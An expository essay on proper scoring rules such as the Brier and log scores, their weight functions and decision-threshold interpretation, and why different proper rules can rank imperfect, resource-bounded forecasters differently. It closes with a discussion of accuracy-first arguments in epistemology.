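# Choosing the scoring rule that defines good prediction for resource-bounded agents

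## What is a proper scoring rule, and what makes a predictor bounded?

A weather forecaster has to state one number every evening: the probability that it will rain the next day. The next day it rains or it stays dry, so anyone who wants to know how good she is must set a number such as 0.7 against a plain yes or no. A scoring rule is a function that does this. It takes the stated probability f and the outcome y, with y equal to 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and returns a loss, so lower is better. (Many authors flip the sign and speak of rewards; the mathematics is the same.)

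A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected loss by stating the probability she actually holds. There are infinitely many such rules. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would be best under all of them, so the choice of rule would not matter. But a forecaster, human or machine, with limited time, data or numerical precision can be best under one proper rule and not under another, so we have to choose which rule defines good prediction for such forecasters.

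### Honest reports and expected loss

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that arbitrary scoring systems tempt forecasters to game the score, since it is often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by squared error. For a yes/no event, the Brier score is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. Some forecasting tournaments still use that version.

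His paper works through ten actual forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Someone with no skill would have scored 0.42 by saying 0.3 every time, or 0.44 by saying 0.2 every time. The constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, which means that among cases given probability p, a fraction p come true. It still does more than twice as badly as the real forecaster, because a proper rule measures more than calibration and the real forecaster could tell some wet days from dry ones.

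The other standard rule, the log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the score is −ln f if it rains and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in "Rational Decisions" (1952). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of properness back at least to Good's paper, and the word to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Later authors usually cite their survey as 2007, the date of the journal version.

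To make the definition exact, suppose the forecaster's probability for rain is p and she states f. Write L(1, f) for the loss if it rains and L(0, f) for the loss if it does not. Her expected loss is

R(p, f) = p·L(1, f) + (1 − p)·L(0, f).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, the report f = p makes R as small as it can be. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score R is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², and differentiating with respect to f gives

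dR/df = −2p(1 − f) + 2(1 − p)f = 2(f − p).

For the log score R is −p·ln f − (1 − p)·ln(1 − f), and

dR/df = −p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (f − p) / (f(1 − f)).

Both derivatives are negative when the report f is below p and positive when it is above p. Expected loss is therefore lowest only at f = p, so both rules are strictly proper.

Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. The absolute error |f − y| has an expected value of p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. If p is 0.7, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so the forecaster should exaggerate. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) finds that if |f − y| is raised to a power r, the rule is proper only when r = 2. The paper also describes misclassification loss, which is proper but not strictly proper. This loss is 1 if the report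 falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 has the same expected loss whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 1.

The p in these derivations can be either the forecaster's own belief or the real frequency of rain. In the first case, properness guarantees that she cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than p. In the second, it guarantees that over many days a forecaster who reports p will beat one who does not. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets both readings as exercises. Neither guarantee is much help in comparing two forecasters who are both wrong. If both reports are too high, the one nearer to p is at least as good under every proper rule, because expected loss never falls as the report moves away from p. If one is too high and the other too low, properness alone does not determine which is better.

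The two strictly proper rules do differ a good deal in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.908 |

Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 barely reduces the loss under either rule if the event happens. If it does not, the Brier loss grows by 0.018 and the log loss by 2.3. The Brier loss is at most 1, but the log loss is unbounded, so a single forecast of 1 for an event that does not happen makes a forecaster's average loss permanently infinite. A common safeguard is clipping, which restricts stated probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

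### The weight function

Both derivatives above have the form (f − p)·w(f), with w equal to 2 for the Brier score and to 1/(f(1 − f)) for the log score. Every smooth proper rule for yes/no events has this form. If honest reporting is to be optimal for every p, the derivative of R must vanish at f = p:

p·L′(1, p) + (1 − p)·L′(0, p) = 0.

Rearranged, this says that −L′(1, p)/(1 − p) and L′(0, p)/p are the same number. Call that number w(p). Integrating, and setting the loss of a perfect report to zero, gives the two halves of the rule:

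- if the event happens, L(1, f) = ∫ from f to 1 of (1 − t)·w(t) dt;
- if it does not, L(0, f) = ∫ from 0 to f of t·w(t) dt.

The weight function w must be nonnegative, and the rule is strictly proper if w is positive everywhere. Buja and colleagues centre their account on w because choosing w is the same as choosing the rule.

Setting w(t) = 1 gives (1 − f)²/2 if the event happens and f²/2 if it does not, which is half the Brier score. Authors commonly call this the Brier score anyway, since doubling every loss changes no comparison between forecasters. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives exactly the log score. It cancels one factor in each integral, leaving ∫ from f to 1 of 1/t dt, or −ln f, if the event happens, and ∫ from 0 to f of 1/(1 − t) dt, or −ln(1 − f), if it does not.

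An older description of the same structure starts from H(p) = R(p, p), the loss that an honest forecaster expects. For the Brier score this is p(1 − p), and for the log score it is Shannon's entropy. The graph of H is an arch. The expected loss of a fixed report f, plotted against p, is a straight line that touches the arch at p = f and lies on or above it everywhere else, so no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The weight function w = −H″ measures how sharply the arch bends. L. J. Savage gave this representation in "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations" (1971). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general characterisation for finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery with the extension to outcomes of any kind, such as tomorrow's temperature.

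Buja and colleagues also introduced a convenient range of weight functions, the beta family:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) · (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Raising α and β together moves weight toward the middle of the probability scale, and lowering them together moves it toward the ends. Boosting, the first entry below, is a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into one strong one.

| α = β | Rule | w(t) | Loss if the event happens | Weight at 0.99 relative to 0.5 |
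|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | boosting loss (times two) | (t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | 2√((1 − f)/f) | 127 |
| 0 | log score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | −ln f | 25 |
| 1 | half the Brier score | 1 | (1 − f)²/2 | 1 |
| 2 | no common name | t(1 − t) | (1 − f)³/3 − (1 − f)⁴/4 | 0.04 |

As α and β grow further, the weight concentrates at one half if they are equal, and the rule, suitably rescaled, approaches misclassification loss. If they are unequal, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β) instead. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers illustrate the problem with too much concentration using α = 30 and β = 90, which puts most of the weight near 0.25. The rule is strictly proper, but someone who always says 0.85 gets practically the same score as someone who always says 0.5. They call such a rule "practically non-strict".

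### A rule as a crowd of decision makers

The variable t in the integrals is the probability above which a decision-maker should act. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert loses 10,000 dollars if she cancels and it stays dry, and 40,000 if she goes ahead and it rains. If the probability of rain is p, cancelling has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 10,000 and going ahead has an expected cost of p × 40,000, so she should cancel when p is above 0.2. Rescaling the two costs to add up to 1 makes them 0.2 and 0.8, so the threshold equals the rescaled cost of a false alarm (cancelling when it stays dry).

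We can imagine one decision maker for every threshold t between 0 and 1, each treating the forecaster's f as the true probability. If it rains, those with thresholds above f each lose 1 − t because they failed to act. If it stays dry, those with thresholds below f each lose t because they acted. Weighting the losses at each threshold by w(t) and adding them up gives the two integrals of the previous section. A proper scoring rule is therefore a mixture of yes/no decisions, weighted by w.

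Schervish (1989) proved the general version of this result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*. It covers essentially every proper rule for yes/no events, including rules that put positive weight on a single threshold. One example is misclassification loss, which puts all its weight on a threshold of one half.

Under this reading, the Brier score fits a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The log score fits one whose thresholds cluster near both ends, where some people act on a one-in-a-thousand chance and others act only when nearly certain. The log score's total weight is infinite, so its losses have no upper limit. The weight at a threshold combines how many people decide there with how much each has at stake, so a few decisions about dams or reactors could justify as much weight near zero as many decisions about umbrellas. Buja and colleagues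 conclude that someone who knows roughly which threshold matters should choose a w that peaks around it. The peak should have some width, since the exact costs are usually unknown.

### Excess loss

Some of any forecaster's loss is unavoidable. If the true probability of rain is 0.5, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. What a forecaster can be blamed for is the excess loss, the expected loss of her report minus that of the true probability; the literature also calls it the divergence of the rule. Since the derivative of R with respect to the report is (f − p)·w(f), integrating from p to f gives

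R(p, f) − R(p, p) = ∫ between p and f of |p − t|·w(t) dt.

The decision makers' choices explain each part of the formula. Someone whose threshold is below both p and f acts under either probability, and someone whose threshold is above both doesn't act under either, so the forecaster's error doesn't harm them. Only people whose thresholds lie between p and f make the wrong decision, and each has an expected loss of |p − t|. This loss is small when t is close to p, because the person was nearly indifferent between acting and not acting.

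For the Brier score the integral is (f − p)², which depends only on the size of the error. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)), which also depends heavily on where the error occurs. Forecasting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50 gives an excess log loss of 0.0002, while forecasting 0.02 when it is 0.01 gives 0.0031, about sixteen times as much. The Brier excess is 0.0001 in both cases. For small errors under any smooth rule, the excess is close to ½·w(p)·(f − p)², so the weight function determines how heavily the rule penalizes errors at each point of the scale.

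### What a scoring rule can elicit

A loss function can elicit quantities other than the probability of an event. A feature of an uncertain quantity is elicitable if it is the optimal report under some scoring rule. The mean is elicitable using squared error. If someone reports a number x for tomorrow's temperature Y and incurs the loss (Y − x)², her expected loss is the variance of Y plus the square of the gap between x and the mean, so she minimises it by reporting the mean. The probability of rain is the mean of a variable that is 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, which also explains why squared error elicits it. Absolute error elicits the median. For a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, the median is 0 or 1 unless the chances are even, which is why absolute error leads to the exaggeration found earlier.

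The variance is not elicitable on its own. Suppose some scoring rule always made the variance the unique best report. A quantity certain to equal 0 or certain to equal 1 has variance 0, so 0 would be the best report in both cases. If a fair coin decides whether the quantity is 0 or 1, the expected loss of any report is the average of its losses in the two certain cases. The best report would therefore still be 0, even though the variance is now 1/4.

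A forecaster can still supply the variance along with the mean by reporting the means of Y and Y², which are both elicitable. The variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y. Carelessness about this has led statisticians to use improper rules. For example, Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for choosing between models that adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster improves her score by reporting a variance of zero, whatever she believes.

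### The kinds of bound

A bounded predictor is limited in computation, information, the precision of its reports, or the set of functions it can represent, and these limits work differently.

Let X be everything the forecaster may use, such as a barometer reading and a satellite image, and let p*(X) be the true probability of rain given X. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, sets the forecaster's target in just this way: the forecast should match the distribution of the outcome given the available information. Compare p*(X) with any other predictor f(X) that uses the same information. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, give the argument, which takes three lines and holds for every proper rule:

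E[L(Y, p*(X))] = E[ E[L(Y, p*(X)) | X] ]

≤ E[ E[L(Y, f(X)) | X] ]

= E[L(Y, f(X))].

The first and last steps average over days with the same X, then over all days. The middle step applies the definition of proper to each group of days. The weight function doesn't appear in any step, so p*(X) is best under every proper rule. Which predictor is best can depend on the choice of proper rule only when some bound rules out p*(X) or when the predictors have different information.

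Gibbs and Tibshirani also bound a predictor's largest excess loss across proper losses that stay between 0 and 1. It is at most twice the average distance between f(X) and p*(X), and at least the square of that distance divided by 210. So a predictor that is off by 0.05 on average is at most 0.1 worse than p* under any of these losses. The bounds don't cover the log score, because it is unbounded.

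Estimating p*(X) accurately is hard even when a forecaster has all the relevant measurements, because it learns from a finite number of past cases. If the probability can be any function of k inputs that changes no faster than some fixed rate, even the best method's average error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k + 2)), where n is the number of cases. With ten inputs, halving the error at that rate takes about four thousand times as much data.

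A predictor can also be bounded in computation. Suppose someone is asked for the probability that the billionth decimal digit of π is a 7. She has all the information she needs, because the definition of π determines the digit, so p* is either 0 or 1. But she doesn't have time to compute the digit, and 0.1 may be the most sensible answer she can give.

A limit on precision restricts what a forecaster can report rather than what she knows. She may have to answer in steps of ten percentage points or stay inside a clipping range. The best report available to her can depend on the scoring rule. If her probability is 0.995 and she can report only 0.99 or 0.999, she should report 0.999 under the Brier score and 0.99 under the log score.

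The last kind of bound concerns the functions a predictor can represent. Logistic regression maps a weighted sum of its inputs to a number between 0 and 1. If temperature is its only input, it cannot represent a risk that is high on cold and hot days but low in between. More data can only bring it closer to the best fit among the curves it can represent.

When a predictor cannot attain p*(X), "best" must be defined relative to a comparison class of predictors. Learning theorists study properties that a predictor can have without being p*. One is multiaccuracy, which requires the errors Y − f(X) to be uncorrelated with every test function in a given class. If the test functions are indicators of particular towns or seasons, the forecasts are right on average in each. A more ambitious target is an omnipredictor, a single predictor that does about as well as the best member of the comparison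 class under every loss in a family, even though the best member may differ between losses.

Buja and colleagues give an inequality that shows why the best member of a class can change with the scoring rule. A single model fitted under a mixed rule such as the Brier score has a loss at least as large as the one obtained by fitting a separate model for each threshold t and combining their losses with the rule's weights w(t). The two losses are equal if the class contains p*(X), because that function is best at every threshold. Otherwise, the single model may have to accept worse decisions at some thresholds to make better ones at others, and the weight function determines which.

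## Why do two honest rules disagree about which bounded predictor is best?

The simplest disagreement involves one forecaster and one question. Suppose she believes that an event has a 5% probability, but she can only answer 1% or 10%. Under the Brier score, her excess loss is the squared distance from her belief, which is 0.0016 for 1% and 0.0025 for 10%, so she should say 1%. Under the log score, the excess loss is 0.041 for 1% and 0.017 for 10%, so she should say 10%. Both rules are strictly proper, so she would say 5% under either if she could.

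To find the belief at which her best answer switches, set the expected losses of the two answers equal. For the Brier score,

p(0.99)² + (1 − p)(0.01)² = p(0.90)² + (1 − p)(0.10)²,

which simplifies to 0.1701p = 0.0099(1 − p), so p = 0.055. For the log score,

−p·ln 0.01 − (1 − p)·ln 0.99 = −p·ln 0.10 − (1 − p)·ln 0.90,

which simplifies to p·ln 10 = (1 − p)·ln 1.1, so p = ln 1.1 / (ln 10 + ln 1.1), or about 0.040. The two rules call for different answers whenever her belief lies between 4.0% and 5.5%.

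Both numbers follow from the weight function w. The derivative of expected loss with respect to the report f is (f − p)·w(f), so the extra expected loss from reporting b instead of a is the integral of (t − p)·w(t) from a to b. That integral is zero, and the better report switches, when p equals the average of the thresholds between a and b, weighted by w. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so its switching point is the midpoint. The log score's weight falls from 101 at a threshold of 0.01 to 11 at a threshold of 0.10, so its switching point is below the midpoint.

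### Two forecasters in opposite orders

The same thing happens when we compare two forecasters who can report any number but make different mistakes. Suppose half of the questions have a true probability of 0.02 and half have a true probability of 0.5. Forecaster A is right on the 0.5 questions but far too confident on the 0.02 questions. Forecaster B is right on the 0.02 questions but somewhat off on the 0.5 questions.

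| Forecaster | Report when the truth is 0.02 | Report when the truth is 0.5 | Mean excess Brier loss | Mean excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.043 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

A is better by a factor of about 25 under the Brier score, but B is better by a factor of about four under the log score. The excess loss adds up |p − t|·w(t) over the thresholds between the truth and the report. B's error covers thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6, where the log score's weight is about 4 and the Brier score's is 2, so B's excess log loss is about twice its excess Brier loss. A's error covers thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.02, where the Brier weight is still 2 but the log weight falls from 10,000 to 51, so A's excess log loss is about 220 times its excess Brier loss.

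These are long-run averages, so a short tournament may not reveal A's weakness. Among fifty questions with a true probability of 0.02, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. Then A's forecasts of 0.0001 get a better log score on those questions than B's correct forecasts of 0.02.

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that if two reports miss the true probability by the same amount on opposite sides, the Brier score ranks them equal and the log score favours the one nearer to one half. When the true probability is 0.9, for example, a report of 0.85 has an excess log loss of 0.011 and a report of 0.95 has one of 0.021. The log score can even favour the report with the larger error. A report of 0.94 is closer to 0.9 than 0.85 is, so it does better under the Brier score, but it does slightly worse under the log score. The spherical score, which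 is also strictly proper, favours the more confident of two reports with equal errors, because its weight function, (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2), is largest at one half.

Machete starts from Savage's remark that any grounds for choosing among scoring rules must come from "departures of actual subjects from the ideal". By that standard, the choice between A and B depends on which mistake does more harm, and properness does not determine that.

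### Fitting a model that cannot be right

The scoring rule affects which parameter values are best for a statistical model. Minimising a proper loss over a restricted class finds the member closest to the true distribution p*, where distance is the average excess loss under that rule. Unless the class contains p*, different rules can lead to different members.

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives an example that can be solved exactly. It concerns forecasts of a mean rather than of a probability, but means also have a whole family of suitable losses, each with a weight function. Patton uses weights proportional to e^(at). Setting a = 0 gives squared error, a positive a puts more weight on high values, and a negative a puts more weight on low ones. Suppose Y equals X² plus noise, where X is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and the forecaster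 wrongly fits a straight line. The best line is

- 2X under squared error;
- 4X − 3 when a = 0.25;
- X + 0.75 when a = −0.5.

These lines have the slope of the true curve at X = 1, X = 2 and X = 0.5 respectively. The forecaster can match the curve's slope at only one point, and the weight function determines which. A wrong model doesn't always make the rules disagree. In this example, if X had mean zero, the best line would be the same flat line for every value of a.

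Buja and colleagues use this dependence to fit models for particular decisions. Concentrating the weight function around the threshold that matters, which they call "tailoring", can make a model useful for one kind of decision even if it is wrong overall. Their first example, taken from Hand and Vinciotti, has two inputs that range over a square. The true probability rises with the angle around one corner, so the points with probability 0.3 lie on a straight line from that corner at 27 degrees, those with probability 0.5 lie on a line at 45 degrees, and so on up to 90 degrees. Logistic regression on the two inputs produces only parallel boundaries, so it can match any one of these lines but not two at once.

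Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted the model under the log score. The fitted lines all ran roughly parallel to the 45-degree boundary, including the line meant to mark a probability of 0.3. When they refitted the model with a beta weight function concentrated around 0.3, that line came out close to the true boundary, which is at 27 degrees. But all the other fitted lines were then parallel to that boundary too, so a user whose threshold is 0.7, and whose true boundary is at 63 degrees, is likely to be worse off than under the log score.

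The effect was smaller in real data. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes from the medical records of 724 Pima Indian women. They used ordinary logistic regression on 200 random splits of the data, and on another 200 splits they used the same model with a weight function centred on 0.9. They compared the loss from the resulting yes/no decisions at several thresholds. The tailored fit was significantly better at 0.95, borderline at 0.90 and marginally worse at 0.50.

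Fitting with the log score also has advantages whatever the later decision is. If the model is correct, the log score makes the most efficient use of the data. It is also easier to minimise. Combined with the logistic curve, it gives a convex problem, so a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Buja and colleagues show that within the beta family this convexity holds only when α and β both lie between −1 and 0, which excludes the Brier score. Patton warns that with little data, fitting with a loss that gives stable estimates can produce forecasts that do better on the evaluation loss than fitting with the evaluation loss itself.

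### Three conditions for a safe ranking

Patton also proves that the ranking of two forecasters under one loss guarantees the same ranking under all the others if three conditions all hold: one forecaster has all the information the other has and more, both use correctly specified models, and neither model contains estimation error. The better-informed forecaster could have issued the other's forecasts, so the three-line argument of the previous section applies to her.

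If any one of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton shows this with simulated series in which each value depends on the previous five, again using the weights e^(at):

- *Wrong models.* Forecasting that the last value will repeat beats averaging the last two values when a is near zero, and loses to it when a is further from zero.
- *Estimation error.* A correct five-lag model, estimated from only 36 observations, beats a two-lag model near a = 0. Once a is beyond about 0.4 in either direction, the simpler model wins.

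The condition on information is perhaps the most surprising, because it can fail even when both forecasters make perfect use of what they know. In Patton's example, one forecaster sees frequent small shocks and the other sees rare large ones. In a version with probabilities, half of the questions are close calls, with a true probability of 0.45 or 0.55 equally often, and the other half are long shots, with a true probability of 0.001 or 0.039 equally often. Forecaster C can tell the two kinds of close call apart but says 0.02 for every long shot. Forecaster D can tell the two kinds of long shot apart but says 0.5 for every close call. Both are perfectly calibrated, but C has the lower mean excess Brier loss (0.0002 against 0.0013) and D has the lower mean excess log loss (0.0025 against 0.0059).

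In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and conclude that the rule has to suit the application.

Patton compares real forecasts of American inflation between 1982 and 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts came first, a survey of professional forecasters second and a survey of consumers third. The order changed under losses that penalised errors in one direction more heavily, although with at most 136 quarters of data none of the differences was statistically significant. The ranking does not always depend on the rule, since one individual professional beat another under every loss Patton tried. He advises anyone who asks for forecasts to announce the exact loss in advance. Asking for "the mean" or "the probability"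 isn't enough, because a forecaster with an imperfect model needs to know which imperfections matter.

### When every rule agrees

All proper rules agree on a best predictor when the cases are divided into fixed groups and the predictor must give each group a single probability, which it can choose freely. Expected loss R(p, f) is linear in p, so the average loss of a report f over a group equals R(p̄, f), where p̄ is the group's average true probability. By the definition of proper, f = p̄ is a best report under every such rule. This result doesn't cover the forecaster with only two possible answers, because she cannot report the average.

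The agreement ends as soon as the predictor also chooses the groups. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions and then gives each final group the proportion of events observed in it. Buja and colleagues point out that the standard tree algorithms all use these proportions but judge possible splits by different criteria, one derived from the log score and another from the Brier score. In the example with close calls and long shots, a tree with room for one more split should divide the close calls under the Brier score and the long shots under the log score. (A person deciding which question to investigate faces the same choice.)

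On the diabetes data, the trees differed from the first split. With the Brier criterion, the tree split first at a plasma glucose of 127, near the middle of the range. With a weight function that emphasises high probabilities, it split first at a glucose of 166, which separated off a tenth of the cases, 86% of them diabetic. With a weight function that emphasises low probabilities, it split first on body mass index, at 23.2, which separated off a group of whom under 2% were diabetic.

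Rules also agree about two given predictors when one of them is at least as good at every threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, turn this into a practical test. For each threshold t they define an elementary score, which is the loss of the decision maker from the previous section whose threshold is t. Their Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s, plots each predictor's average elementary score against t. The area under a predictor's curve is half its average Brier score, and any other proper score is the same area with each threshold weighted by w(t). If predictor A's curve is never above predictor B's, A dominates B, and no choice of weights can put B ahead. If the curves cross, a weight function concentrated where B's curve is lower will put B ahead, so all proper rules agree only when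 one predictor dominates the other.

The curves for the first pair of forecasters above differ in two places. A's is higher between 0.0001 and 0.02, and B's is higher between 0.5 and 0.6, so neither dominates.

With real forecasts, it's enough to check finitely many thresholds, because each curve is made of straight segments that can jump or bend only at a probability the forecaster has stated. Ehm and colleagues therefore compare two forecasters at every probability that either has stated and just below it. If one forecaster is at least as good as the other at all of these points, it dominates in that sample.

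In one of their examples, professional forecasters and a statistical model based on interest rates both gave probabilities that the American economy was shrinking in the current quarter. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower average loss at every threshold, partly because they had news from within the quarter that the model lacked, but the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. Another example used artificial data modelled on ten participants in a forecasting project, and one forecaster dominated the other in only 3 of the 45 pairs.

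This is consistent with *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019), which calls domination a "rare situation", and with *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which says not to expect it between two models of roughly equal accuracy, such as a neural network and a boosted model. The guide adds that random variation in the outcomes distorts the curves. Barendse and Patton's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (2021) develops formal tests for comparing forecasts across a whole family of losses at once, including the family in a Murphy diagram.

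Ehm and colleagues accept Patton's advice to announce a single loss when forecasters are paid for their work. They recommend the diagram when nobody can specify the loss. A national weather service, for example, has many users whose costs it doesn't know.

### Would a better model remove the problem?

One could object that if the rules disagree because the model is wrong, we should fix the model rather than think harder about scoring rules.

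Much of this is right. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help rigid models such as logistic regression much more than flexible ones. They suggest that boosting works well despite its loss function, which puts even more weight on extreme probabilities than the log score does, because the models it builds are so flexible. Gibbs and Tibshirani's bound from the previous section similarly implies that the choice among proper losses that stay between 0 and 1 matters less as models improve.

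Under the log score, being close to the truth on average doesn't guarantee a good score. A predictor could be exactly right except on one question in a million, where it gives probability 0 to an event whose true probability is 0.001. Its average distance from the truth is one part in a billion, but its expected log loss is infinite. Clipping the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1 would keep the loss finite, but someone would still have to choose the clipping range.

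Two rules can also keep disagreeing about which model is better as both models improve. For small errors the excess loss is about ½·w(p)·(f − p)². Suppose two models err equally often, the first only where the true probability is 0.02 and the second only where it is 0.5, and the second's errors are twice as large. The second model's excess Brier loss is then four times the first's. Under the log score the weights at the two points are 51 and 4, so the first model's excess loss is about three times the second's. If both models' errors shrink in proportion, the losses get smaller but these ratios stay about the same.

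Real models do not reach p*, because data are limited and, as the previous section showed, the error shrinks slowly when there are many inputs. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates large networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data and finds that the choice of rule still matters for them. With finite samples or a restricted class of models, different strictly proper rules can lead to different fitted distributions and different rankings on new data.

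A forecaster who wants to switch to the better model may first have to choose a loss, because the choice can determine which model is better. In another of Patton's simulations, with a series that behaves much like American inflation, the correct model's parameters were estimated from 100 observations. Under squared error, that model did worse than a forecast that the last value would repeat. Under losses that weighted high or low values heavily enough, it did better.

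## Does the aim of accuracy single out one rule?

A forecaster may have no practical use for her probabilities and simply want them to be close to the truth. If there were one correct measure of closeness, it would settle the choice of scoring rule for everyone. Philosophers have looked for such a measure since the late 1990s in a programme called accuracy-first epistemology, in which they try to derive the norms of rational belief from the aim of accuracy alone. They call degrees of belief credences and treat a scoring rule as a measure of how inaccurate a credence is. Most who defend a single rule favour either the Brier score or the log score.

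### Symmetry and the Brier score

In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten derived the Brier score from four axioms, which Douven summarises in *Scoring in Context*. Reordering the possible outcomes must not change the score, and neither must adding an outcome to which the forecaster gives probability zero. The rule must also be strictly proper. The fourth axiom, which Selten called neutrality, requires the excess loss to be symmetric, so reporting f when the truth is p must be penalised as much as reporting p when the truth is f. The log score satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth.

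For yes/no events, a short calculation shows how much neutrality does. Suppose p is less than f. The excess loss from reporting f when the truth is p is ∫ from p to f of (t − p)·w(t) dt, and the excess loss with the roles swapped is ∫ from p to f of (f − t)·w(t) dt. If these are equal for every p and f, then differentiating the equation with respect to f gives

(f − p)·w(f) = ∫ from p to f of w(t) dt,

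and differentiating it with respect to p gives the same equation with w(p) in place of w(f). So w(f) = w(p) for every pair, the weight function is constant, and the rule is the Brier score up to scale. The log score is far from symmetric. Reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.5 has an excess log loss of 1.61, and reporting 0.5 when the truth is 0.01 has one of 0.64.

Selten defended symmetry on grounds of fairness. He argued that when we don't know which of two theories is right, a scoring rule should penalize the wrong one equally, whichever it is. But evidence against the wrong theory can accumulate faster in one case than in the other. Excess log loss reflects this, because it is the average strength of the evidence that each observation gives against the wrong theory. Flips of a fair coin refute the claim that heads has a probability of 0.01 much faster than trials of an event with a probability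 of 0.01 refute the claim that its probability is 0.5.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a counterexample without extreme probabilities. Paula gives probability 1/2 to an event A whose true probability is 1/4. Quentin gives 1/4 to an unrelated event B whose true probability is 1/2. By neutrality, their errors are equally bad. Now suppose that each also has the correct probability for the other event, and that both know the events are independent. If we score them on the four possible combinations of A and B, Paula's excess Brier loss is 4/64 and Quentin's is 5/64, even though neither has made a new mistake. Under the log score, their excess losses are 0.131 and 0.144, whether we score one event or the combinations. A defender of neutrality can correctly reply that the Brier score is still symmetric on the four combinations, but one then has to choose between symmetry and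 a measure of error that stays the same when someone adds correct opinions on other matters.

### Accuracy arguments for probabilism

The Brier score is also central to arguments for probabilism, the thesis that credences should obey the probability axioms. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Her loss, the sum of the two squared errors, is 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would have been 0.50 either way. For any incoherent set of credences (one that breaks the axioms), some coherent set has a lower Brier loss in every possible case and is said to dominate it.

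James Joyce turned this mathematical fact into a philosophical argument in 1998. He listed conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, rather than assuming the Brier score, and proved that dominance follows from them. One condition was that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, their midpoint is strictly less inaccurate. His reason was that if a step in some direction does not improve accuracy, a second equal step in the same direction should not improve it either. Patrick Maher replied in 2002 that this reason supports only the weaker condition that the midpoint is no more inaccurate than the two sets, and that the theorem fails under that condition. Richard Pettigrew reviews Joyce's argument and later attempts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*.

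In 2010 Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew gave conditions that only the Brier score meets. The crucial condition is that inaccuracy must increase with the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the credences and the truth values. Pettigrew now concedes that they gave no reason to prefer this distance to others. If we add up the absolute differences instead, their remaining conditions lead to absolute error. When exactly one of three possibilities must be true, someone who gives 1/3 to each has an absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives 0 to each has an absolute error of only 1. So the proof that the Brier score is the only acceptable measure relies on a premise that already assumes a distance based on squared differences.

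Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, tested how much depends on the square. He replaced the exponent 2 with n and considered someone who has the same credence x in each of r exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. Her loss is (1 − x)ⁿ + (r − 1)xⁿ whichever outcome occurs, and for n above 1 it is lowest at

x = 1 / (1 + (r − 1)^(1/(n − 1))).

When the exponent n is 2, the best credence in each outcome is 1/r, so the credences add up to 1. With three outcomes, the best credences add up to 1.005 if the exponent is 2.01 and 0.995 if it is 1.99. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, they are 1/4 each and add up to 7. Norton concludes that the argument's result comes from a finely tuned scoring rule and hardly at all from the idea of accuracy.

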